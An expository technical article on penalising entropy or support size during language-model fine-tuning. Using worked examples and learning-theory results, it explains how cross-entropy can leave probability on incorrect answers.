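# Entropy and support size as penalties on unsupported outputs in language-model fine-tuning

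## Fine-tuning on demonstrations and the probability it leaves unconstrained

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on example answers. For example, developers who want a model to solve school mathematics problems collect problems with worked solutions and adjust the model until those solutions become probable. The standard loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the example answers. Some of the remaining probability goes to wrong answers.

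In *Entropy Regularization* (September 2026), Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari proposed limiting that stray probability by penalising the number of outputs with a probability above zero. That number is intractable to compute and has no usable derivative, so they instead penalise entropy, a measure of how widely probability spreads. Other researchers reward entropy in the same kind of training. There are arguments for both approaches, and they depend on what cross-entropy leaves unconstrained.

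### How a language model assigns probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen2.5, the family of open models that Dhanakshirur and colleagues used in their experiments, has 151,936 of them. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

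$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{u_w}}$$

where $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain only what other tokens lose. And since an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, however absurd it would be as a continuation.

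To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampled decoding draws one at random according to the probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each odd token in the tail of the distribution is rare, there are so many that plain sampling picks them often enough to produce weird sentences.

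The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) notes that drawing tokens one at a time from these conditional distributions is the same as drawing the whole text from their product. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If every token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.37, and the remaining 63 per cent goes to other texts. Many of those will be harmless rewordings, but some won't be.

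A model seen in this way, as a rule that gives every possible output a probability for each prompt, is a policy.

### What cross-entropy measures

SFT usually comes second in the training of a language model, after pretraining on huge amounts of text and before training on people's preferences between answers. For one example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

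which training lowers on average over the data set. With natural logarithms, an answer at probability 0.5 costs 0.69, an answer at 0.9 costs 0.11, and an answer at probability one costs nothing.

Cross-entropy compares a model's distribution with a target distribution, using one term for every token in the vocabulary. In SFT, the target assigns probability one to the token in the example and zero to all others, so only that token's term remains. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, object that this target treats the observed token as the only right one, when a prompt often allows several lines of reasoning and many phrasings. They split the design of a target into two choices: how much probability to assign to the observed token, and how to distribute the rest. Plain SFT assigns all of it to the observed token,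 but a real model never quite reaches that target, so some probability remains on other tokens.

The other tokens do lose probability during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the token's current probability, minus one if it is the token in the example. If the example in the toy case above continues with "all", the derivatives are −0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the others, and a step of gradient descent raises the first logit and lowers the rest in those proportions. These numbers would be the same whether "the" was a good continuation or a blunder. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, reach the same point by rewriting cross-entropy as a form of reinforcement learning. The reward is one divided by the token's probability for the demonstrated token and zero for every other token, so the others lose probability only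 because the softmax has to sum to one.

Fine-tuning runs are usually too short to drive the example answers to probability one on every prompt, so some probability remains on other outputs. Dhanakshirur and colleagues, for example, make three passes over their data. The model's performance on new prompts matters most, and the loss has no term for those prompts. Where the remaining probability goes on them depends on what the network learned in pretraining and fine-tuning.

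### One problem, one demonstrated solution

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with solutions in ordinary language. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among sixteen people, and the task is to find how many each person gets. The solution in the data set multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6.

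There are many other ways to reach the answer. Each batch has 24 cookies, which is 1.5 per person, so four batches make 6 per person. Or 8 dozen cookies shared among 16 people is half a dozen each. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) put the number of valid solutions to a mathematics question in the millions, counting differences in wording, spacing and punctuation. They argue that the aim of fine-tuning is usually to produce any one of these solutions, not to match the habits of whoever wrote the examples.

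The demonstrator is the source of the example answers. Because the same person may solve a problem in different ways, the theory treats the demonstrator as a probability distribution over answers, and the training set typically contains one draw from it for each problem. The verifier is a test that accepts or rejects an answer. For GSM8K, it compares the final number with the reference; for programming tasks, it is a set of unit tests. (Cobbe and colleagues use "verifier" to mean a second neural network that estimates whether a solution is right.) The correct set $C_x$ of a prompt $x$ consists of all answers that the verifier accepts.

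A solution is therefore "correct" if it passes the verifier's check. If the verifier checks only the final number, the correct set includes a solution with two mistakes that cancel out to give 6. Cobbe and colleagues warn that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Joshi and colleagues mean something stricter by "correct", an answer that would earn full credit.

Verifier risk is the probability that an answer sampled from the policy fails the test:

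$$R(\pi) = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, y \notin C_x \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $D$ is the distribution of prompts. For a single prompt, this is the total probability outside the correct set. To keep the arithmetic small, we assume the cookie problem has only four possible answers and compare two policies.

| Answer | Final number | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
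| 8 dozen, 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 (demonstrated) | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 per batch, times 4 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 12 = 48, 48 ÷ 16 (one dozen per batch) | 3 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 × 2 = 8, 8 ÷ 16 (dozens never converted) | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| **Cross-entropy on the demonstration** | | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Verifier risk** | | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The loss is identical for both policies, but Policy A fails one time in ten and Policy B nearly one time in two. Always returning the most probable of the four answers would also hide this difference, because the demonstrated solution is the most probable under both. Dhanakshirur and colleagues observe more generally that policies with very different verifier risks can produce the same greedy output.

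The table shows only that A and B have the same cross-entropy on this example. It gives no reason to expect training to end up at B, and a decently pretrained model may well lean towards A. A more careful construction gives a stronger result, in which a policy that makes errors has lower cross-entropy than one that never does.

### Missing, unsupported and incorrect outputs

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero, and the support size is the number of those outcomes. Policies A and B both have a support size of four. An unsupported output is one outside the demonstrator's support, meaning the demonstrator would never give it. Treating "unsupported" as a synonym for "incorrect" or "not in the training data" can lead to errors in an argument about penalties.

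The solution that works out 1.5 cookies per batch is missing from the training data, which contain a single, different solution to this problem. But a problem writer could easily have written the missing solution, so it lies within the demonstrator's support.

An answer can be correct but unsupported, meaning that no demonstrator would write it. For example, a solution could work in binary, writing 96 as 1100000, deleting the last four digits to divide by 16, and reading the remaining 110 as 6. Every step is valid and the verifier accepts the result, but nobody would explain the cookie problem to a schoolchild this way.

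The solution that ends in 3 cookies is incorrect. It is also unsupported if the demonstrator never makes mistakes. Dhanakshirur and colleagues assume this by requiring the demonstrator's support to lie inside the correct set. Under that assumption, every incorrect output is unsupported and every unsupported output is missing from the data, but neither converse holds. Real data depart slightly from this assumption. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that less than 2 per cent of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors.

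A policy that stayed within the support of such a demonstrator would have zero verifier risk, which is why controlling support is attractive. The policy would also lose the binary solution, which is some loss to a user who wants variety but none to a user who wants one right answer. In practice, nobody can observe the demonstrator's full support. A data set with one solution per problem reveals only one member of it, and a penalty computed from the model's own probabilities does not show whether an alternative is the 1.5-cookie solution or the 48-cookie mistake.

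The softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a language model's support contains every string of tokens up to the maximum length. Qwen2.5 has about 23 billion possible two-token strings alone. Counting the support is informative only if we choose a threshold below which probabilities are treated as zero. The alternative is to replace the count with a smooth measure of spread.

### Shannon entropy and the sign of the term

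The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome has probability one, and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ outcomes are equally probable. The toy distribution over "all", "the", "your" and "that" has an entropy of 1.21 nats, against a maximum of 1.39 for four words. The maximum for Qwen2.5's vocabulary is 11.9 nats. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so researchers mostly compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position in a text, which *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) defines as token-level entropy.

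The two cookie policies have the same entropy, 1.00 nats. They contain the same four probabilities in a different order, and the order does not affect entropy. So neither cross-entropy nor entropy distinguishes a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 47 per cent on this prompt. Lowering entropy by sharpening the distribution would reduce the risk under both policies, because the demonstrated answer is the most probable. It would increase the risk if the 48-cookie mistake were the most probable, as it might be on a prompt outside the training set.

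An entropy penalty is a loss term that lowers the entropy $H$, and an entropy bonus is one that raises it. The penalty adds $\lambda H$ to the cross-entropy loss and the bonus subtracts it, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength. Papers don't always use the terms this way. *PAEC* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, describes a "lower-bound entropy penalty" that is zero while average entropy stays above a floor and grows with the square of the shortfall below it. That term counts as a bonus here because it pushes entropy up.

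Some fine-tuning methods reward entropy and others penalize it, for different reasons. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the entropy bonus as a way to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early. A model that makes the same attempt every time stops finding better ones. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that cross-entropy drives the model onto the single demonstrated path at the expense of variety, and it encourages diversity at selected tokens. Dhanakshirur and colleagues lower entropy to reduce wrong answers when the model gets one attempt.

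These two complaints about SFT, that the model is too concentrated and that it is too spread out, concern different rows of the cookie table. The complaint in *SED-SFT* applies to the 1.5-cookie solution, which loses too much probability, and that of Dhanakshirur and colleagues applies to the 48-cookie mistake, which keeps too much. Cross-entropy pushes down on both in the same way, so a single model can have both faults.

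## How cross-entropy can prefer a policy that is wrong more often

Policies A and B in the cookie table have the same cross-entropy, so the loss does not favor either one. Dhanakshirur and colleagues construct a set of policies in which the one with the lowest training loss is wrong a quarter of the time, even though another policy in the set is never wrong.

### The three-answer example

Every prompt has three possible answers. Answers 1 and 2 are correct and answer 3 is wrong. The demonstrator picks one of the two correct answers with equal probability, so the true policy is (1/2, 1/2, 0) on every prompt. Each rival policy has a fixed list of guesses, one per prompt, about which correct answer the demonstrator will show. It gives the guessed answer probability 5/8, the other correct answer 1/8 and the wrong answer 1/4. The set contains one rival for every possible list of guesses.

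| Policy on a given prompt | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (wrong) | Loss if 1 is shown | Loss if 2 is shown | Verifier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Rival that guesses 1 | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.470 | 2.079 | 1/4 |
| Rival that guesses 2 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 2.079 | 0.470 | 1/4 |

Suppose no prompt appears twice in the training data. Each demonstration is 1 or 2, and there is a rival policy for every possible list of guesses, so at least one rival's guesses match all the demonstrations. Such a rival has a loss of 0.470 on every example, compared with 0.693 for the true policy. Minimising cross-entropy therefore selects a rival, whose verifier risk is 1/4 on every prompt, including those in the training set.

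The selected rival has only memorised coin tosses. On new prompts, its guesses match the demonstrator half the time and its average loss is 1.27, well above 0.693. A developer who computed the loss on held-out demonstrations would notice this overfitting. Its unusual side effect is that the rival also puts a quarter of its probability on a wrong answer.

The side effect occurs because the set of policies excludes any that give their guessed answer probability one. Such a policy would fit the data even better, with a loss of zero, and would never be wrong. A neural network could come close to it, so although the example proves that a low training loss does not guarantee a low verifier risk, it does not show that a real fine-tuning run ends up with a policy like the rival. The errors also occur only when answers are sampled. Greedy decoding would avoid them, because every rival's most probable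 answer is its guess, and both possible guesses are correct.

### Why more examples do not help

Dhanakshirur and colleagues use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning standard. A learning method meets it if, for every tolerance $\epsilon$ and every failure probability $\delta$, some number of examples brings the method's risk within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's risk in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same number has to work for every distribution of prompts and every demonstrator in the class.

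Cross-entropy fails because of that last condition. Take any number of examples $m$ and draw the prompts uniformly from a pool of $m^2$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair coincides with probability $1/m^2$, so the chance of any repeat is below one half. With 1,000 examples, for instance, the pool has a million prompts, and all 1,000 draws differ about 61 per cent of the time. Whenever they do, a rival wins. Collecting a million examples doesn't escape the problem, because another distribution has a pool of a trillion prompts. The published proof uses a smaller pool, of $m(m-1)/2$ prompts, and a lower probability, 1/8. (For two examples that formula gives a pool of one prompt, where both draws must coincide, but any larger pool repairs the slip.)

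With a fixed pool, more data helps because prompts repeat with different answers, and no list of guesses can match both. By the losses in the table, a rival has a lower loss than the true policy as long as fewer than about 14 per cent of the examples contradict its guesses. Once every prompt has appeared many times, about half of the examples contradict them, and the true policy has the lower loss. Fine-tuning data usually look more like the large pool, with one solution per problem, as in GSM8K.

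In this set of policies, a learner could ignore the data and always return (1/2, 1/2, 0). Its two answers are possible under every policy in the set, so they are correct whichever policy is the demonstrator. This led Dhanakshirur and colleagues to penalise support size. The true policy has two possible answers and every rival has three, so a strong enough penalty reverses their order.

### Two candidate verifiers are enough

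Joshi and colleagues had already found failures of this kind while assuming only that the true reward function belongs to a known list, and nothing about the demonstrator's habits. A reward function scores answers from 0 to 1, and a verifier is a reward function that gives only 0 or 1. Joshi and colleagues study maximum likelihood, which selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable and is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. They prove in two theorems that it can fail even when the list contains only two verifiers and the demonstrator is always correct.

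In one of the theorems, the possible answers are 0 and 1. A strict verifier accepts only 0, and a lenient one accepts both. The strict verifier is the true one, so every demonstration is 0. The learner may choose any policy whose answers are all accepted by one of the two verifiers, which allows every policy because the lenient verifier accepts both answers. Maximum likelihood requires the answer 0 only on the training prompts, so a maximum-likelihood policy can answer 1 on every other prompt. If the pool of prompts is a hundred times larger than the training set, that policy is right on at most 1 per cent of prompts.

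Another policy with the same likelihood answers 0 to every prompt and is always right, so the theorem shows only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails. Choosing between the two policies requires a criterion other than entropy or support size, because both give exactly one answer to each prompt.

The other theorem removes this freedom by allowing only one policy per verifier, which chooses uniformly among the answers that the verifier accepts. Suppose there is a single prompt, for which a narrow verifier accepts ten answers and a wide one accepts eleven, with only one answer in common. The wide verifier is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. The narrow verifier's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/10, and the wide verifier's policy gives it 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the narrow policy, which is right one time in ten. Each further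 example strengthens this preference by multiplying the likelihood ratio in favor of the narrow policy by 1.1. With larger sets of answers, the selected policy's accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. A penalty on entropy or support size would also favor the worse policy here, because the narrow policy has lower entropy and smaller support.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues describe the failure in this earlier work as one that occurs when the policy class cannot model the demonstrator. That fits the example with ten and eleven answers, where the demonstrator repeats one answer and both policies spread their probability over several. It doesn't fit the example with strict and lenient verifiers, where the policy class includes the demonstrator and the problem is that it also includes far too many other policies.

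Joshi and colleagues replace likelihood with a weighted vote among the candidate verifiers, which all start with a weight of one. For each training prompt, the learner outputs the answer accepted by the candidates with the largest total weight, and then receives the demonstration. It sets the weight of every candidate that rejects the demonstration to zero, and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's output. The other weights do not change.

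The learner is never told whether its output was correct, yet it makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates. It outputs the answer with the most weight behind it, so doubling never adds more weight than zeroing removes, and the total never exceeds its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true verifier always accepts the demonstration, so each mistake doubles its weight. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which cannot exceed $|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whereas a plain majority vote among the surviving candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to $|\mathcal{R}|$. In the two examples above, the vote is right from the first prompt, because both candidates support the answer 0 in one example and the shared answer in the other.

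To turn this into a policy, the learner goes through the training set once, saves its voting rule at every step, and answers each new prompt with a saved rule chosen at random. If all the demonstrations are correct, its verifier risk is at most

$$\frac{16 \log |\mathcal{R}| + 12 \log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of correct answers per prompt does not enter the bound.

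A direct implementation is impractical because it stores a weight for every candidate, and a neural network with $n$ 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32n}$ possible settings. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem. Dhanakshirur and colleagues give this computational burden as a reason to keep training the policy itself and change only the loss.

### When maximum likelihood succeeds

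Joshi and colleagues also prove a guarantee in favour of cross-entropy. Suppose the demonstrator is always correct and its policy belongs to a known finite class $\Pi$. Then the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises likelihood over $\Pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\text{demonstrator}) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

where the value $V$ is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. The demonstrator's value is one, so the left side is the verifier risk of $\hat\pi$. For 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.6 per cent. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, a weaker general bound still holds: the gap to the demonstrator is at most the square root of the same expression, here 8 per cent.

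The guarantee works because maximum likelihood recovers the demonstrator's whole distribution. The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's distribution $P$ and the policy's distribution $Q$, which is the sum of $(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)})^2$ over all answers $y$. If the demonstrator is never wrong, $P(y) = 0$ on every wrong answer, so each wrong answer adds $Q(y)$ to the sum. These terms add up to the verifier risk of $Q$, so a policy close to the demonstrator in this distance cannot have a high risk.

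Cross-entropy thus has a guarantee when the class of policies that could have produced the demonstrations is small, but not when only the class of verifiers that could define correctness is small, as the examples with two verifiers show. Joshi and colleagues argue that assuming a small verifier class is strictly weaker than assuming a small policy class when the demonstrator is always correct. Every small policy class yields an equally small class of verifiers, each accepting whatever its policy can output. The reverse fails because a single verifier that accepts two answers is compatible with infinitely many demonstrators, who mix the two in different proportions. They also find a small policy class implausible for real data, because it would require a model of how particular students write their solutions.

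The three-answer example is consistent with the guarantee. Its demonstrator belongs to the class, but a pool of $N$ prompts has $2^N$ rivals, so the bound is at least $4.2N/m$. When $N = m^2$, this exceeds one and so places no limit on a probability. If the pool is fixed instead, the bound falls to 10 per cent after roughly 42 examples per prompt.

For language models, neither guarantee is informative if the class size is calculated from the number of parameters. The class of policies with 1.5 billion 32-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|$ of up to 33 billion, and with the 8,500 problems of GSM8K the maximum-likelihood bound is more than 20 million. The voting bound is no better for a verifier of that size. Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model only a little, so the number of policies it could reach in practice may be far smaller. The practical relevance of both theorems depends on that number,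 which neither provides.

### A correct answer that nobody demonstrates

The weighted vote needs a finite list of candidates. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies which classes of verifiers, including infinite ones, are learnable at all when each prompt has at most $\ell$ correct answers. It compares a learner that sees all the correct answers to each training prompt with one that sees only one, as in SFT.

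One of their examples has three possible answers. Every verifier in the class except one accepts answer 1 on all prompts, and also accepts either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. The exception accepts 2 and 3 on all prompts and never accepts 1. A learner that sees every correct answer to just one prompt can therefore tell whether 1 is always correct. If it is, the learner can always answer 1, and otherwise it can always answer 2, without ever being wrong. A single yes-or-no reply about whether 1 is correct would also be enough.

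Suppose the demonstrator never shows answer 1. The data are then a pattern of 2s and 3s, which could come from either kind of verifier. A policy that always answers 1 is either always right or always wrong, depending on whether 1 is correct. Choosing between 2 and 3 is always correct under the exceptional verifier, but under one of the others it is wrong about half the time on new prompts, because the pattern may be arbitrary. The best compromise answers 1 a third of the time and still has a worst-case error rate of one third. No number of demonstrations and no change to the loss can lower that rate, because the data lack the necessary information.

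Hanneke and colleagues show that this is the general obstacle when the number of possible answers is finite. The intersection of two verifiers accepts only the answers that both accept, and it applies only to prompts where such an answer exists. They show that a class of verifiers is learnable from one correct answer per prompt if and only if the intersections of up to $\ell+1$ of its members are learnable from complete sets of correct answers. If several verifiers fit all the demonstrations, the learner cannot tell which is true, so it has to look for answers that all of them accept. In the example, one verifier accepts 1 and a pattern of 2s and 3s. Its intersection with the exceptional verifier accepts only the pattern, which is impossible to predict on new prompts if it is arbitrary.

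The number $\ell+1$ comes from a counting argument. If a group of verifiers has no common answer on a prompt, then whenever one verifier accepts an answer, another in the group rejects it. Each verifier accepts at most $\ell$ answers, so any one verifier, together with a rejecting verifier for each answer it accepts, forms a subgroup of at most $\ell+1$ verifiers with no common answer.

Even learnable classes can require many demonstrations. About $\epsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations are enough to reach error $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. Learning the same classes from complete sets of correct answers takes about $1/\epsilon$ sets. With three correct answers per prompt ($\ell = 3$), cutting the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent can therefore require 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many complete sets.

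The construction behind the lower bound is easiest to picture for $\ell = 2$, with prompts as the cells of an $n \times n$ grid and answers 1 and 2. In each cell, a hidden coin toss picks one answer to be correct. The other answer is also correct, unless it is answer 1 in a single hidden row or answer 2 in a single hidden column. The demonstrator always shows the answer picked by the coin toss, so the demonstrations never reveal the row or the column. In a cell outside the training data, each answer is wrong with probability $1/(2n)$. To do much better, the learner must have seen most of the $n^2$ cells.

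This is the worst case, and Hanneke and colleagues note that other classes, equally complex by their measure, need only about $1/\epsilon$ demonstrations. The exponent is also of little use for ordinary text, where $\ell$ is enormous. Joshi and colleagues' voting bound does not grow with $\ell$, but it is compatible with the new bound because it covers finite classes and the hard classes here are infinite.

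### Correct answers usually stay within reach

All these failures concern a single sampled answer. If a user can draw several and check them, the prospects are better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how often a trained policy $\hat\pi$ makes the demonstrator's answers much rarer than the demonstrator $\pi_D$ does:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

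Lower values are better. If this quantity is 0.02 for $N = 100$, then 2 per cent of the demonstrator's answers are at least 100 times less likely under the trained policy than under the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a user draws $N$ answers and keeps the best.

Their main theorem is that maximum likelihood reaches good coverage with fewer examples than it needs for a good cross-entropy on new data. For a finite class of policies and $m$ examples, the bound has the form

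$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|\Pi|}{m \log N} + \frac{\log K_N + \log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

up to constant factors. Here $K_N$ is the number of representative policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to within a factor of $N^c$, for a small constant $c$. Both the first term and $K_N$ shrink as $N$ grows. The length of the answers doesn't appear explicitly, whereas the excess cross-entropy of a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length.

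Missing a rare answer can make cross-entropy infinite while barely reducing coverage. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two answers and gives one of them only once in a thousand times. There is a 61 per cent chance that this answer never appears in 500 demonstrations of the same prompt. If it doesn't appear, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, and the expected cross-entropy on new data is infinite. The policy misses only 0.1 per cent of what the demonstrator would say.

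The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to the model class, though Chen and colleagues prove weaker versions without that assumption. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' cross-entropy kept getting closer to the demonstrator's, but their coverage got worse at some stages. For large $N$, coverage predicted pass@N, the share of problems solved in at least one of $N$ attempts, better than cross-entropy did.

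The rivals in the three-answer example have perfect coverage for any $N$ above 4. The demonstrator gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2, and a rival gives it at least 1/8, which is smaller by a factor of at most four. A user who takes one sample from a rival gets a wrong answer a quarter of the time. Five independent samples are all wrong with probability 1/1,024, so a user who can run the verifier on five answers will hardly notice the defect.

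## Support size and the entropy that stands in for it

The support penalty that fixes the three-answer example has no effect on a language model. Softmax gives every string of tokens some probability, so the penalty would add the same constant to every policy's loss. Dhanakshirur and colleagues instead penalise entropy, which belongs to a family of smooth counts with support size at one end. Entropy can rank two policies in the same order as support size or in the opposite order.

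### Why support size does not work as a training loss

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes a little when the probabilities change a little, but support size changes in jumps. If a policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) moves a thousandth of its probability to the third answer, its support size goes from 2 to 3, and moving another tenth leaves it at 3. The derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out the same problem with counting species in ecology, where raising a species' share of a community from 0 to 0.0001 adds one to the count.

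A computed softmax sometimes contains zeros because of rounding. 32-bit arithmetic can represent positive numbers down to about $10^{-45}$, while the 16-bit half-precision format stops at about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest one has a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so it can be in the support in 32-bit arithmetic but not in half precision.

Counting only the outputs that appear in practice avoids this. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning with a verifier, places a question inside a model's "empirical support" if at least one of a fixed number of sampled answers passes. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so it will almost certainly not be counted, even though softmax keeps it in the support. This is a sensible way to evaluate a model,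 but a count of samples also changes in jumps.

The count would be hard to minimise even if some probabilities were exactly zero. Pan and Yan (2024), in *Efficient sparse probability measures recovery via Bregman gradient*, note that optimising a count of non-zero entries is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Statisticians usually penalise the sum of the absolute values instead, but probabilities always sum to one, so this penalty is the same for every distribution.

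*Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* (Li, Rangapuram and Slawski, 2016) proves that no convex penalty can replace support size. A convex function's value at an average of several points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The uniform distribution over $n$ outcomes is the average of the $n$ distributions that each make one outcome certain. A penalty on spread must be lower at all $n$ of these than at the uniform distribution, so it cannot be convex.

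Without convexity, training can converge to different solutions. Entropy is zero at every distribution that makes one outcome certain, whether that outcome is right or wrong. The starting point and the cross-entropy term determine which of these distributions training approaches.

Li and colleagues also object to entropy on practical grounds, because its derivative with respect to a probability becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero. They prefer a penalty based on the sum of squared probabilities. The objection matters for methods that adjust probabilities directly and set some of them to zero. Language-model training adjusts logits instead, and the derivative of entropy with respect to a logit stays finite.

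### An output layer with true zeros

Softmax is not the only way to turn scores into probabilities. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, introduced a function that returns the probability distribution closest to the vector of scores in ordinary Euclidean distance. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

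where $\tau$ is the one value that makes the results sum to one.

Sparsemax turns scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 into probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. The two highest scores sum to 1.8, but probabilities must sum to 1, so sparsemax subtracts 0.4 from each. The third score is below this threshold of 0.4, so its probability is zero. If it rose above 0.4, its token would enter the support. Sparsemax therefore produces zeros but does not make the number of non-zero outputs differentiable, because that number still changes in jumps.

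It also rules out ordinary cross-entropy, because a single demonstrated token with probability zero makes the loss on the whole training set infinite. Martins and Astudillo built a different loss whose derivatives have the familiar form of probability minus target. If the demonstration shows the third token in the example, the loss is 1.06 and the derivatives are 0.6, 0.4 and −1, so a gradient step raises the third score. If it shows the first token, the derivatives are −0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the third score gets no update.

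Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, tried to use this in fine-tuning language models and ran into two problems. Sparsemax makes a token certain once its score leads all others by one, so a fully trained model would offer no variety. Decoding the same scores with softmax restores variety but also the tail of bad tokens, because training stopped lowering their scores once sparsemax had set their probabilities to zero. In the worst case, the tail receives almost all the probability. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a token that leads every other by exactly one has a sparsemax probability of one but a softmax probability of about 0.002 per cent.

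Their remedy keeps softmax for decoding and adds $-\log(1 - t)$ to the training loss, where $t$ is the total softmax probability of the tokens outside the sparsemax support, excluding the demonstrated token. This term is closer to a support penalty than entropy is, because it takes probability from tokens outside the support without favouring any token inside it, while entropy can also fall when probability shifts from one plausible token to another.

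### Effective support size

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000 both have a support size of two. Grendár, in *Effective Support Size* (2006), wanted a measure that is 2 for the fair coin and close to 1 for the other, and asked for four properties. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities and not depend on the order of the outcomes. It should be 1 when one outcome is certain, $n$ when all $n$ outcomes are equally probable, and between 1 and $n$ otherwise. Adding an impossible outcome should not change it. The measure for two independent choices together should be the product of their separate measures, so a choice among three equally probable options combined with a choice between two should give six.

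A whole family of measures has these properties:

$$S_\alpha(p) = \left(\sum_{y} p(y)^\alpha\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\ \alpha \neq 1$$

The number $\alpha$ is called the order, and the logarithm of $S_\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy of that order. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, every non-zero probability raised to the power $\alpha$ approaches 1, so $S_\alpha$ approaches the support size. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $S_\alpha$ approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, and $S_1$ is defined as this limit. For the biased coin, $S_1$ is 1.008. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $S_\alpha$ approaches one divided by the largest probability.

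The sum of squared probabilities used at order 2 is the chance that two independent draws give the same outcome, and *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) describes $S_2$ as the reciprocal of this pair-collision probability. If two sampled answers match one time in five, the effective number of answers is five.

| Distribution | $S_0$ (support size) | $S_1$ (exponential of entropy) | $S_2$ | $S_\infty$ |
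|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
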